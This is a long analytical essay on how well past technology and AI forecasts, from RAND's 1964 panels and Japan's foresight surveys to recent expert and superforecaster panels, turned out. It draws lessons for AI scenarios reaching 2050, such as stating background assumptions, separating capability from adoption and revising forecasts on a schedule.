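| Machine that scores over 150 on IQ tests | RAND, 1964 | 1984 to 2000 | 2023, on verbal tests | 2020s |
| Car autopilots and automated highways | RAND, 1964 | 2000 to 2010 | 2020, as taxis in one city | Only in some cities |
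| Programming by voice | Japan, 1977 | 1996 | 2020s | 2020s |
| Fast development of large, error-free software | Japan, 1992 | 2009 | Partly, in the 2020s | No |
| Office automation displaces 25% of the workforce | RAND, 1964 | 1975 | | Not by that date |

### Translation, speech and diagnosis

RAND's science panel expected automatic translation by 1972, and its automation panel expected grammatically correct translation a few years after that. A Canadian system began translating weather bulletins in 1977, but such bulletins use a small vocabulary and the same few kinds of sentence. Translation of ordinary text became reliably grammatical only after 2016, about 40 years later than the automation panel expected.

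The dictation machine that AI experts predicted arrived about 30 years late. IEEE Spectrum defined it strictly, as a typewriter that could follow normal speech with no more errors than a human typist. In 1974 a machine could reliably transcribe a vocabulary of 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time. By the mid-1980s, when the experts expected a prototype, the best systems could recognize thousands of words, but speakers still had to pause after each one.

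A medical prototype did arrive on time. In a 1979 trial, a program called MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did. Doctors never used it routinely, partly because it covered only a small area of medicine, someone had to type in every finding, and it was unclear who would be legally responsible for its mistakes. MYCIN also fell well short of the experts' forecast of a machine that would take its data directly from patients.

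Firschein and his colleagues knew most of the obstacles. They gave the example of a complaint about a car that runs over a toy in a driveway, in which "it was your fault", "it shouldn't have been there" and "it was nicked and had to be repaved" use the same pronoun for different things. To understand the last phrase, a reader needs to know that people repave driveways, not toys. Programmers at the time had to enter such knowledge by hand, and the more facts a reasoning program had, the longer it took to prove anything. Firschein and his colleagues called the perception problem "far from any satisfactory solution". They also warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate what is possible in the longer term.

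The experts nevertheless expected prototypes within about a decade, perhaps partly because the survey asked about products, and it is easier to imagine a product than to add up the unsolved problems behind it. A critic of the field compared its researchers to a man who climbs a tree and thinks he has solved part of the problem of reaching the Moon. The survey also had practical faults. It took about five hours to complete, and some experts answered half-heartedly. Most rated themselves "moderately expert", so the organisers could not easily give more weight to those who knew most.

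### Networks and stored data

Forecasts about moving and finding information were much more accurate. American lawyers could search the full text of court decisions by computer from 1973, slightly earlier than RAND had forecast. Japan's experts forecast in 1971 that people could book travel anywhere in the world through one network by 1980 and consult foreign databanks by 1987. Yokoo points out that every early survey included such topics and that they described much of what the internet now provides, although none used the word "internet".

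Professionals usually got these services close to the forecast date, and the public got them ten or more years later. In 1987, for example, Japanese experts expected people across the country to be trading second-hand goods through an exchange system by 1994, but online auctions became popular in Japan around 2000.

These forecasts were easier because engineers already knew how to do the job. An American airline was taking reservations by computer in the early 1960s, so a worldwide system mostly required more machines, cheaper machines and better lines between them. A computer can also store and send a document without understanding it. Muehlhauser lists the four items that Albright's panel rated best, and one is cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Light pipes are optical fibres, which now carry most of the world's data.

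Time reported in 1966 that the media theorist Marshall McLuhan expected many people to be working from home by telecommunication by 2000. The technology allowed most office workers in rich countries to do so by the early 2000s, but few did until the pandemic forced them to in 2020.

### Error-free software by 2009

Experts in Japan's 1992 survey expected that by 2009 better verification would let programmers quickly develop large software free of errors. The 2009 panel judged that technical difficulty had prevented this.

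Programmers normally look for errors by running a program on sample inputs, which can never cover every case. Even a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. In formal verification, someone instead writes an exact statement of what the program must do and proves mathematically that it holds for every input. A second program then checks each step of the proof.

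The method already worked in 2009, when Australian researchers completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took 20 person-years. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300, so the panel was right that nobody could yet verify large software quickly.

Most of that time went into writing the proofs, and in the 2020s AI models began to do some of this work. Such a proof can show, for example, that a program won't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

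This achieves part of what the experts forecast. Verification has become faster, but it has not eliminated errors, because a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and a proof cannot reveal a mistake in the statement of what the program should do. Under NISTEP's definitions, a panel would probably now call the topic partly realized, more than a decade late. The verdict of technical difficulty holds up well, because programmers lacked a machine that could write the proofs.

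The panel's explanation for the failed forecast of programming by voice has held up less well. In 1977 experts forecast it for 1996, and the panel attributed the failure to low need. In 2009 few programmers would have wanted to program by voice, because they would have had to dictate every bracket. It became practical in the 2020s, once AI models could turn a spoken description into working code. Need had been low because computers could not yet do this, so the underlying error was technical.

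The same panels judged some other forecasts generously. In 1992, experts forecast that artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process would arrive in 2017. The life science panel judged in 2009 that this had already been partly realized, although computers at the time could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

### A quarter of the workforce

RAND's automation panel expected that by 1975 the automation of office work and services would lead to "displacement of 25% of current work force". The panel may have meant a quarter of all American workers, which was 17.6 million people in 1964, or only a quarter of clerical workers, which was about 2.7 million. The first figure is far larger than the 10.7 million people who had clerical jobs.

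Gordon and Helmer report that almost all the panel members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third of them expected social upheaval, while the majority thought countermeasures would prevent the worst. They had the most faith in creating new kinds of jobs and in retraining, and the least in laws to protect household and service jobs from machines.

Many people worried that automation would put people out of work. *The Triple Revolution* (1964), an open letter to President Johnson from the Ad Hoc Committee, a group of academics and activists, argued that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, and called for a guaranteed income. Later that year Congress set up a commission that, according to The New York Review of Books, was meant to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

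The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), came to nearly the opposite conclusion about 1975 from RAND's panel. Using government projections, it expected clerical jobs to increase by about 36 per cent, from 10.7 million in 1964 to 14.6 million in 1975. The actual figure was about 15 million.

The commission distinguished between the displacement of particular workers, which it expected to continue, and the total number of jobs. In its words, "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment stays level if

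growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − decline in hours worked.

Based on the commission's figures of 2.8, 1.9 and about 0.3 per cent a year, output had to grow by about 4.4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising. If slower growth raised unemployment, the commission said the fault would lie with public policy, not technology.

Output did grow more slowly. The projection assumed 3 per cent unemployment in 1975, but after the oil shock the rate was 8.5 per cent, and about 85 million people had jobs instead of the projected 88.7 million. The clerical forecast was still nearly right because offices kept hiring. Computers made records cheaper to keep, so companies kept more of them.

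The commission also had a good reason to expect no sudden break. A study of 20 major innovations had found that even after the Second World War, a basic discovery took an average of 14 years to become a commercial product. Any technology that could transform the economy by 1975 would therefore already be visible in 1966. This argument would not work for a forecast three decades ahead, but the commission did not claim to see beyond one.

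The total number of jobs is not enough to refute RAND's forecast, since many workers may have been displaced and found other work. But if automation had displaced a quarter of the workforce in 11 years, output per hour would probably have risen unusually fast. Instead, growth in output per hour slowed after 1973. Public concern had faded well before then, as the economy improved. According to the Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, unemployment was about 5 per cent when Johnson created the commission and 3.8 per cent when it reported.

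The number of office and administrative support jobs in the United States did eventually fall, from about 23 million in 2000 to about 18 million in 2024, while total employment grew. The decline began about 25 years after RAND's date and was gradual enough for retirements to account for much of it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation programme

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason by logical inference and converse in ordinary language. One target was a system that could translate between Japanese and English with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, leaving people to correct the rest. The plan alarmed the United States and Britain, and both started large programmes of their own.

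The programme spent more than 50 billion yen. Its engineers built parallel computers that could draw over 100 million logical inferences a second, near the low end of their target range. But ordinary computers were improving so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The translation and conversation goals were far from being met.

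Other technology overtook the hardware. The language goals failed because the researchers wrongly assumed that a machine with enough rules and speed could understand language. Machine translation became good about 25 years later through a different method, in which a program finds patterns in huge numbers of examples without anyone writing rules.

### Money, computing power or ideas?

Background shifts may explain the late arrival of machine intelligence, as they may the missing lunar base. In 1966 a committee of American scientists reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the government cut most of its funding. Britain cut AI research after a critical review in 1973, and American military funding became harder to get at about the same time. RAND's panels could not have allowed for these funding changes.

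However, these cuts were mostly a response to poor results. The translation researchers lost their funding because their programs had not worked, unlike NASA, which lost its money after its rocket had succeeded. Researchers who kept their funding did little better. The European Community paid for a large translation project from the late 1970s to the early 1990s without getting a usable system, and the Fifth Generation programme ran for its full term. The cuts may have set the field back some years, but they can hardly explain a delay of several decades.

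The price of computing is a more likely explanation for the slow progress. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks learn from examples, and the main ideas behind them were at least 25 years old by then. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 calculations. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1976, could do at most about 160 million a second, so it would have needed about a hundred years. On this view, computing was too expensive for researchers in the 1970s to have succeeded, whatever ideas they had.

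But the error was still technical, because the experts misjudged how much computing the task required. It was not a background shift, since computing became cheaper at least as fast as most forecasters expected. Rerunning RAND's forecasts with the actual price of computing would probably move the dates earlier and make the errors larger.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that a machine would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match the human brain. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Supercomputers reached it around 2000, but they did not become intelligent. Researchers still lacked good methods, large collections of text and images, and the much greater computing power needed for training.

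### Predictions of human-level intelligence

The most ambitious forecasts were about machines with general human abilities. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines their proposal as one of five cases. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

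In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reached three conclusions that other writers often repeated. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, whenever the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked the same as old ones that had already failed. *AI timeline predictions*, a summary of the data, found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own expected lifetimes.

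Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Moravec, therefore counted as experts in some entries and non-experts in others. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that the finding was wrong.

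Armstrong then regrouped the predictions.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although the data are sparse. Researchers working on general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away still appears in every group except "others".

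The collection may also exaggerate how optimistic the field was, because people with exciting predictions are more likely to publish them. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and most apparently did not expect human-level AI within forty years. They were right, but the collection counts the whole poll as a single prediction.

The resemblance between recent predictions and failed ones is weak evidence that the recent ones will fail too. Someone who always says "in 20 years" will be wrong many times and then right once, using the same words each time. If they said it in 2010, the prediction can't be called wrong before 2030.

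## Lessons for AI scenarios that reach 2050

Governments, economists and forecasting groups are again publishing forecasts that reach 25 years or more ahead, and many of the newest are about AI. Nobody can score them for decades, but the older forecasts suggest what to look for now, starting with what each new forecast assumes about the rest of the world.

### Current forecasts and their assumptions

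Japan's twelfth national survey covers 836 topics and extends to 2055. According to NISTEP's *Outline of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (2024), experts choose one five-year period for each topic's technical success and one for its use in Japan. They also pick up to three things Japan should deal with first. Koiwai's *A Forecast of Society in 2050* (2026) reports that more than 4,700 experts took part in the survey.

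NISTEP also organised workshops that produced twelve scenarios for about 2045 to 2055. *Scenario Survey of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi, 2025) describes three scenarios for each of four themes. In one, growth continues as most governments assume it will. In another, existing systems collapse, and in the third, technology and values both change deeply. The main uncertainties are whether society can hold together and whether people can live with AI and robots without losing their creativity and independence.

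In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, and its standing panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms even a very good professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050.

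That is easy to misread as an even chance by 2050. Half of 80 per cent is only 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which on the panel's other answers happens around 2057. (This is rough, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

The question is also about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from whether it exists. The Institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that it had presented forecasts of the panel's later judgment as direct forecasts of AI progress.

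A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The median for "full automation of labor" moved from 2164 to 2116. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, although the review says the second requires economic deployment as well as capability. The first question asks about all tasks and the second about all occupations, which should be nearly the same, so most of the 69-year gap between the 2023 medians probably comes from the wording.

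*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 per cent in typical official and private forecasts. Respondents also forecast what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent, and they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050.

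Other economists expect far more or far less. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns five published views into growth paths for the world economy. In the lowest, output grows by 2.19 per cent a year, 0.12 percentage points above the trend rate, and in the highest, growth reaches 30 per cent a year. Over 20 years, output would multiply by about 1.5 at the lower rate and by 190 at the higher rate.

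| Forecast | Reaches | What it assumes about the world outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's expert survey | 2055 | No stated condition. Experts choose from a list of things to deal with, such as funding, law and public acceptance |
| Japan's scenarios | 2045 to 2055 | Continued growth, collapse or transformation, without probabilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2100 | Nothing fixed. Each expert allows privately for wars, laws and shortages |
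| Survey of AI researchers | No end date | Scientific work continues without major disruption |
| Karger and colleagues | 2050 | Main forecasts include other trends and shocks. The conditional ones fix only AI progress by 2030 |
| Five growth paths | After 2045 | The world economy stays on its trend until AI changes it |

None of these forecasts gives a probability for its background assumptions. If the panel's date for AGI turns out to be much too early, an assessor will not know whether the experts misjudged AI or failed to expect a war. The researchers' forecast is conditional on science continuing without serious disruption, so any such disruption before 2047 would make it untestable. The five growth paths share one underlying trend, so a slowdown unrelated to AI, like the one after 1973, would make them all inaccurate.

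Japan's scenarios are better than *Interfutures* in one respect, because each theme has to include a collapse. But they don't help a reader decide how much to spend on preventing a collapse.

### How recent AI forecasts have done

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and disease. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to AI advances that later happened.

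| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

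Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. They gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3 per cent, for a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The four results are not independent, though, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the two groups' median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes. So forecasters do not always underestimate new technology. A plausible explanation is that AI test scores depend mostly on software and computing power, while a hydrogen plant also needs cheap electricity, loans and customers.

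Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat the simple baselines of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours these baselines. The group's median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extrapolation either.

Later checks also suggest that experts underestimate AI progress. METR, a research organisation, measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take skilled humans. In spring 2026, the Institute's panel forecast the longest task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so within weeks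 AI had made most of the progress forecast for eight months.

The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people eight hours. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of task AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length it completes 80 per cent of the time grew at the same pace, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

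*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. People using AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the chance is the same every year, 60 per cent over 15 years works out at about 6 per cent a year, so the experts would have thought so early a solution unlikely, though not absurd.

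AI forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s erred in the opposite direction, often by decades, so correcting today's forecasts by a fixed number of years either way would be a mistake. The recent misses also concern how well AI performs on benchmarks. The panel's forecast that AI will assist with 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030 is a better test of whether experts underestimate its use, but it can't be checked for some years.

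A good short-term record also doesn't show whose forecasts about 2100 to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

### Chips, electricity and credit

Three of the background conditions most likely to change are physical or financial, and the first is the supply of chips. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The closest past case is the oil embargo of 1973, when a few exporters also used their control of a vital input for political ends.

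But chips, unlike petrol, can be used for years, so an embargo on them leaves a country with the chips it already has and slows the growth of its computing power. The country falls further behind as rivals buy more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, quarterly sales would grow sixteenfold in three years.

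Electricity is the second condition. Tetlock, Karger and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI to use 7 per cent of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time of the survey. American utilities in the early 1970s also planned for rapid growth in demand, then cancelled reactors when growth slowed. AI's demand for electricity may likewise fall short of forecasts, for example if chips become more efficient. The parallel is weaker on timing, because companies can build a data centre faster than a utility can build a large power station. A shortage of electricity could therefore hold back AI, whereas the usual problem in the 1970s was too much planned capacity.

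Regulators are already worried about the third condition, credit. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and its Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

High interest rates helped to make American reactors uneconomic, but data centres are less exposed to them during construction because they take less time to build. Under the formula used for reactors, interest at 6 per cent adds about 6 per cent to the cost of a two-year project, and interest at 12 per cent adds about 13 per cent. For a ten-year project, the added cost is several times as large. AI is more exposed after construction. A reactor can run for 40 years or more, but companies usually write off AI chips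 within about six, so they must keep raising money to maintain their capacity. A long credit freeze would therefore hit AI sooner than it hit nuclear power and leave less usable equipment behind.

### Law, war and public consent

A scenario for 2050 also needs an assumption about whether governments will let AI developers proceed. In September 2026 two American legislators, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposed a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

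Even a short wait matters if it recurs. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and developers can do nothing useful during the wait (both assumptions are invented). Adding a wait of two or three months to every generation would slow progress by a quarter to a third, so 24 years of progress would take 32 to 36 years.

The Montreal Protocol, which James Hansen's climate scenarios did not anticipate, shows that governments can restrict a profitable technology quickly. But manufacturers could sell substitutes for CFCs, and no country expected the gases to give it a military advantage. Neither condition would hold for an agreement to slow AI.

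In 1964, RAND's panel put the chance of a major war within 25 years at 20 per cent. If that figure applied today, a scenario that assumes peace until 2050 would ignore about a one-in-five chance of war. RAND's experts were considering a war between the great powers, but a smaller war could also disrupt AI, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. War can also speed up a technology that armies want, so it is uncertain whether a war would slow AI development or accelerate it.

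Public opposition is already visible in an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Japan has failed to find a site for its nuclear waste, which can't be buried without local consent. Opponents of AI can block a local data centre in the same way, but they can't easily stop their neighbours from using a service that runs somewhere else. People may also use AI daily while voting for politicians who promise to restrain it.

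### Working rules for a 2050 scenario

Ascher found that core assumptions largely decide a forecast's accuracy, so a scenario should list them with a probability for each. Suppose a forecast for 2050 rests on five: chips remain available, electricity supply keeps up, investors keep lending, governments allow development, and no major war breaks out. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

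0.8^5 = 0.33.

The scenario's author may be confident in each assumption and still describe a world that is unlikely to arrive. The forecast can survive a wrong assumption if the effect is small or another error offsets it. But readers should know that the stated assumptions have only a one in three chance of all holding.

The assumptions are not really independent, since a war over Taiwan could cut off chips, frighten lenders and change the law all at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a shock that breaks all five. If each assumption still has an 80 per cent chance overall, it must hold in 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent, of the futures without the shock. The chance that all five hold is then

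0.9 × (0.8/0.9)^5 = 0.50.

The shared shock makes the central scenario more likely, but it also raises the chance that all five assumptions fail, from about one in 3,000 when they are independent to just over one in ten. In the extreme case where the assumptions always hold or fail together, all five hold 80 per cent of the time. If the failure of one makes the others more likely to hold, the chance that all five hold can fall below 33 per cent, and even to zero.

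A forecaster should also make it possible to rerun the forecast with the inputs that actually occurred, as the climate scientists could. For a model, this means publishing the code and the assumed values, such as spending on chips and the price of electricity. Panels of experts can do something similar by answering conditional questions. Karger and colleagues asked for separate forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In 2030, an assessor can use the forecasts for the scenario that came closest, which removes most of the error about AI's abilities. Errors about wars, interest rates or immigration will remain, because the scenarios don't specify these.

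Each important development in a scenario needs several dates: when AI can do the job, when it can do so at a competitive price, when people widely use it, and when the wider effect appears. MYCIN did well in its 1979 trial, yet wide use of AI diagnosis came more than 40 years later. Karger and colleagues apply part of this rule by telling respondents that the scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, and that a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people.

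Japan's survey separates technical from social dates, but some of its topics still combine too much. One topic, dated 2038, is that wide use of AI and robots will create new work, make working patterns more varied and halve average working hours. The first two parts are much easier to achieve than the third. Japanese working hours fell by roughly a quarter in the 35 years after the late 1980s, so halving them by 2038 would be a very large change. A future panel will probably judge the whole topic "partly realized", and readers will learn little from that.

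The fourth rule is to publish minority views beside the median. NISTEP acknowledges in its outline that the Delphi method can hide minority opinions and miss breakthroughs, as it did with cloning. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questionnaire in the tenth survey moved the forecast date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics and often narrowed the spread of answers by about five years. The narrower spread makes the forecasts look more certain, even though the experts may have learned only what the others thought.

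The median is still worth reporting, since in the 2022 tournament it was much more accurate than a typical individual. The spread is useful for deciding when to prepare. A planner who reads only that the panel expects AGI in 2050 may do nothing for 20 years, while one who also reads that a quarter of the conditional probability falls before 2040 has a reason to prepare now. Since its second annual survey of promising technologies, NISTEP has also collected a separate list of ideas that may prove impossible but would have large effects if they worked (Kurogi 2025, *The 12th Science and Technology Foresight*). This is useful because it keeps a single expert's unlikely idea on record without requiring majority support.

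Finally, a forecast needs scheduled dates for revision, because forecasters tend to keep using outdated assumptions, a problem known as assumption drag. The pandemic began after NISTEP's 2019 survey, so NISTEP ran a follow-up in 2021. The importance score for an ultra-light sensor that detects infections had risen from 1.00 to 1.44, on a scale from 0 to 2. Priorities had changed again by the twelfth survey, and only one of its five most important topics had been in the top ten in 2021.

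Five years is probably too long to wait between AI forecasts. *Trends in Forecasts of Generative and Artificial Intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) counts 14 topics that mention AI in Japan's 1992 survey and none in the 2010 survey, two years before AlexNet. The number rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Some earlier topics described AI under other names, but the experts plainly turned away from the subject just before it began to advance rapidly.

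The Forecasting Research Institute's panel revises much faster. When the institute repeated a question after nine months about AI's impact by 2040, the average answer had risen by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity. But with frequent revision, a forecaster can keep moving a date and never be wrong. The original forecast should stay on the record, and assessors should score both it and the latest version.

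### When AI changes its own background

All of these rules treat AI as separate from the world around it. A serious objection is that AI could change the conditions on which forecasts about it depend, either by speeding up research, including research on AI, or by transforming the economy. In that case, the history of reactors, satellites and vaccines may be a poor guide, because none of those technologies could design its own successor.

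This would also spoil the method of rerunning a forecast. Suppose a model assumes that companies will spend $1 trillion on AI by a certain date, and they spend $3 trillion because AI turns out to be far better than expected. An assessor who puts the real figure into the model will find that much of the error disappears and will attribute the error to investment, although the original mistake was about the technology. A better model would calculate spending from how well AI performs and take as inputs only things that AI has little influence on.

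Some economists have worked out how far such feedback could go. Karger and colleagues describe a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which AI automates both production and research. More output pays for more research, which raises output further, and growth itself speeds up. In ordinary exponential growth, output *Y* grows at a constant rate *g*, so after *t* years it is

*Y* = *Y*₀e^(*gt*).

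If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to output, the result is

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *gt*),

where *g* is now the starting rate. This is called hyperbolic growth. With *g* at 2 per cent, output would become infinite after 50 years. That can't happen, so something must slow the process first, but the economy could change beyond recognition before it did.

| Years | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
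|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| 25 | 1.65 times | 2 times |
| 45 | 2.46 times | 10 times |

The two paths are almost identical for the first decade, so a forecaster who extrapolated the trend would look accurate until shortly before the forecast failed completely. Comparisons of World3 with data up to 2000 had the same weakness.

These models do not show that the feedback will occur. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about half if AI can broadly replace human labour. They listed regulation and physical limits among the obstacles. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can affect are of low value or hard to automate reliably.

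AI agents have at least started to help with AI research. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, of the research tasks it gave its agents that would take a person two to four hours, they had completed an estimated 46 per cent unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions devoted to whether such help will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

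Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organizational change to determine how fast AI affects society. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents. They think institutions would slow the effects of even very capable AI, so their argument about society does not depend on that gap.

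In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four for discovery and eight for trials and approval (the figures are invented). If AI makes discovery instant, the drug still takes eight years, so progress is 1.5 times as fast, however intelligent the AI is.

Kapoor and colleagues treat such a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, since governments could change how they test drugs. Their forecast therefore also depends on institutions adapting slowly, but very capable AI might help people redesign those institutions or give governments a strong motive to hurry.

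Much of the older record supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Working from home, for example, became common only about 20 years after the technology allowed it. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they did not claim that AI's effects would be small. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some of the enthusiasm for it, but it isn't evidence against the argument.

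The history of slow adoption is weaker evidence about AI than about earlier inventions, because an AI agent that can read records and operate existing software removes part of the work that delayed adoption in the past. Someone had to type every finding into MYCIN, and many other technologies spread slowly because people had to learn how to use them. With an AI agent, someone must still accept legal responsibility, which was another of MYCIN's problems.

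Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy is mostly about what very capable AI would do to it, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Better tests of AI's abilities will therefore not settle the dispute, but evidence of its economic effects could. If AI matches Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario by 2030 and American economic growth stays near 2.5 per cent for several years afterwards, that would support Kapoor and colleagues' view. However, growth would also look almost normal for the first few years on the hyperbolic path.
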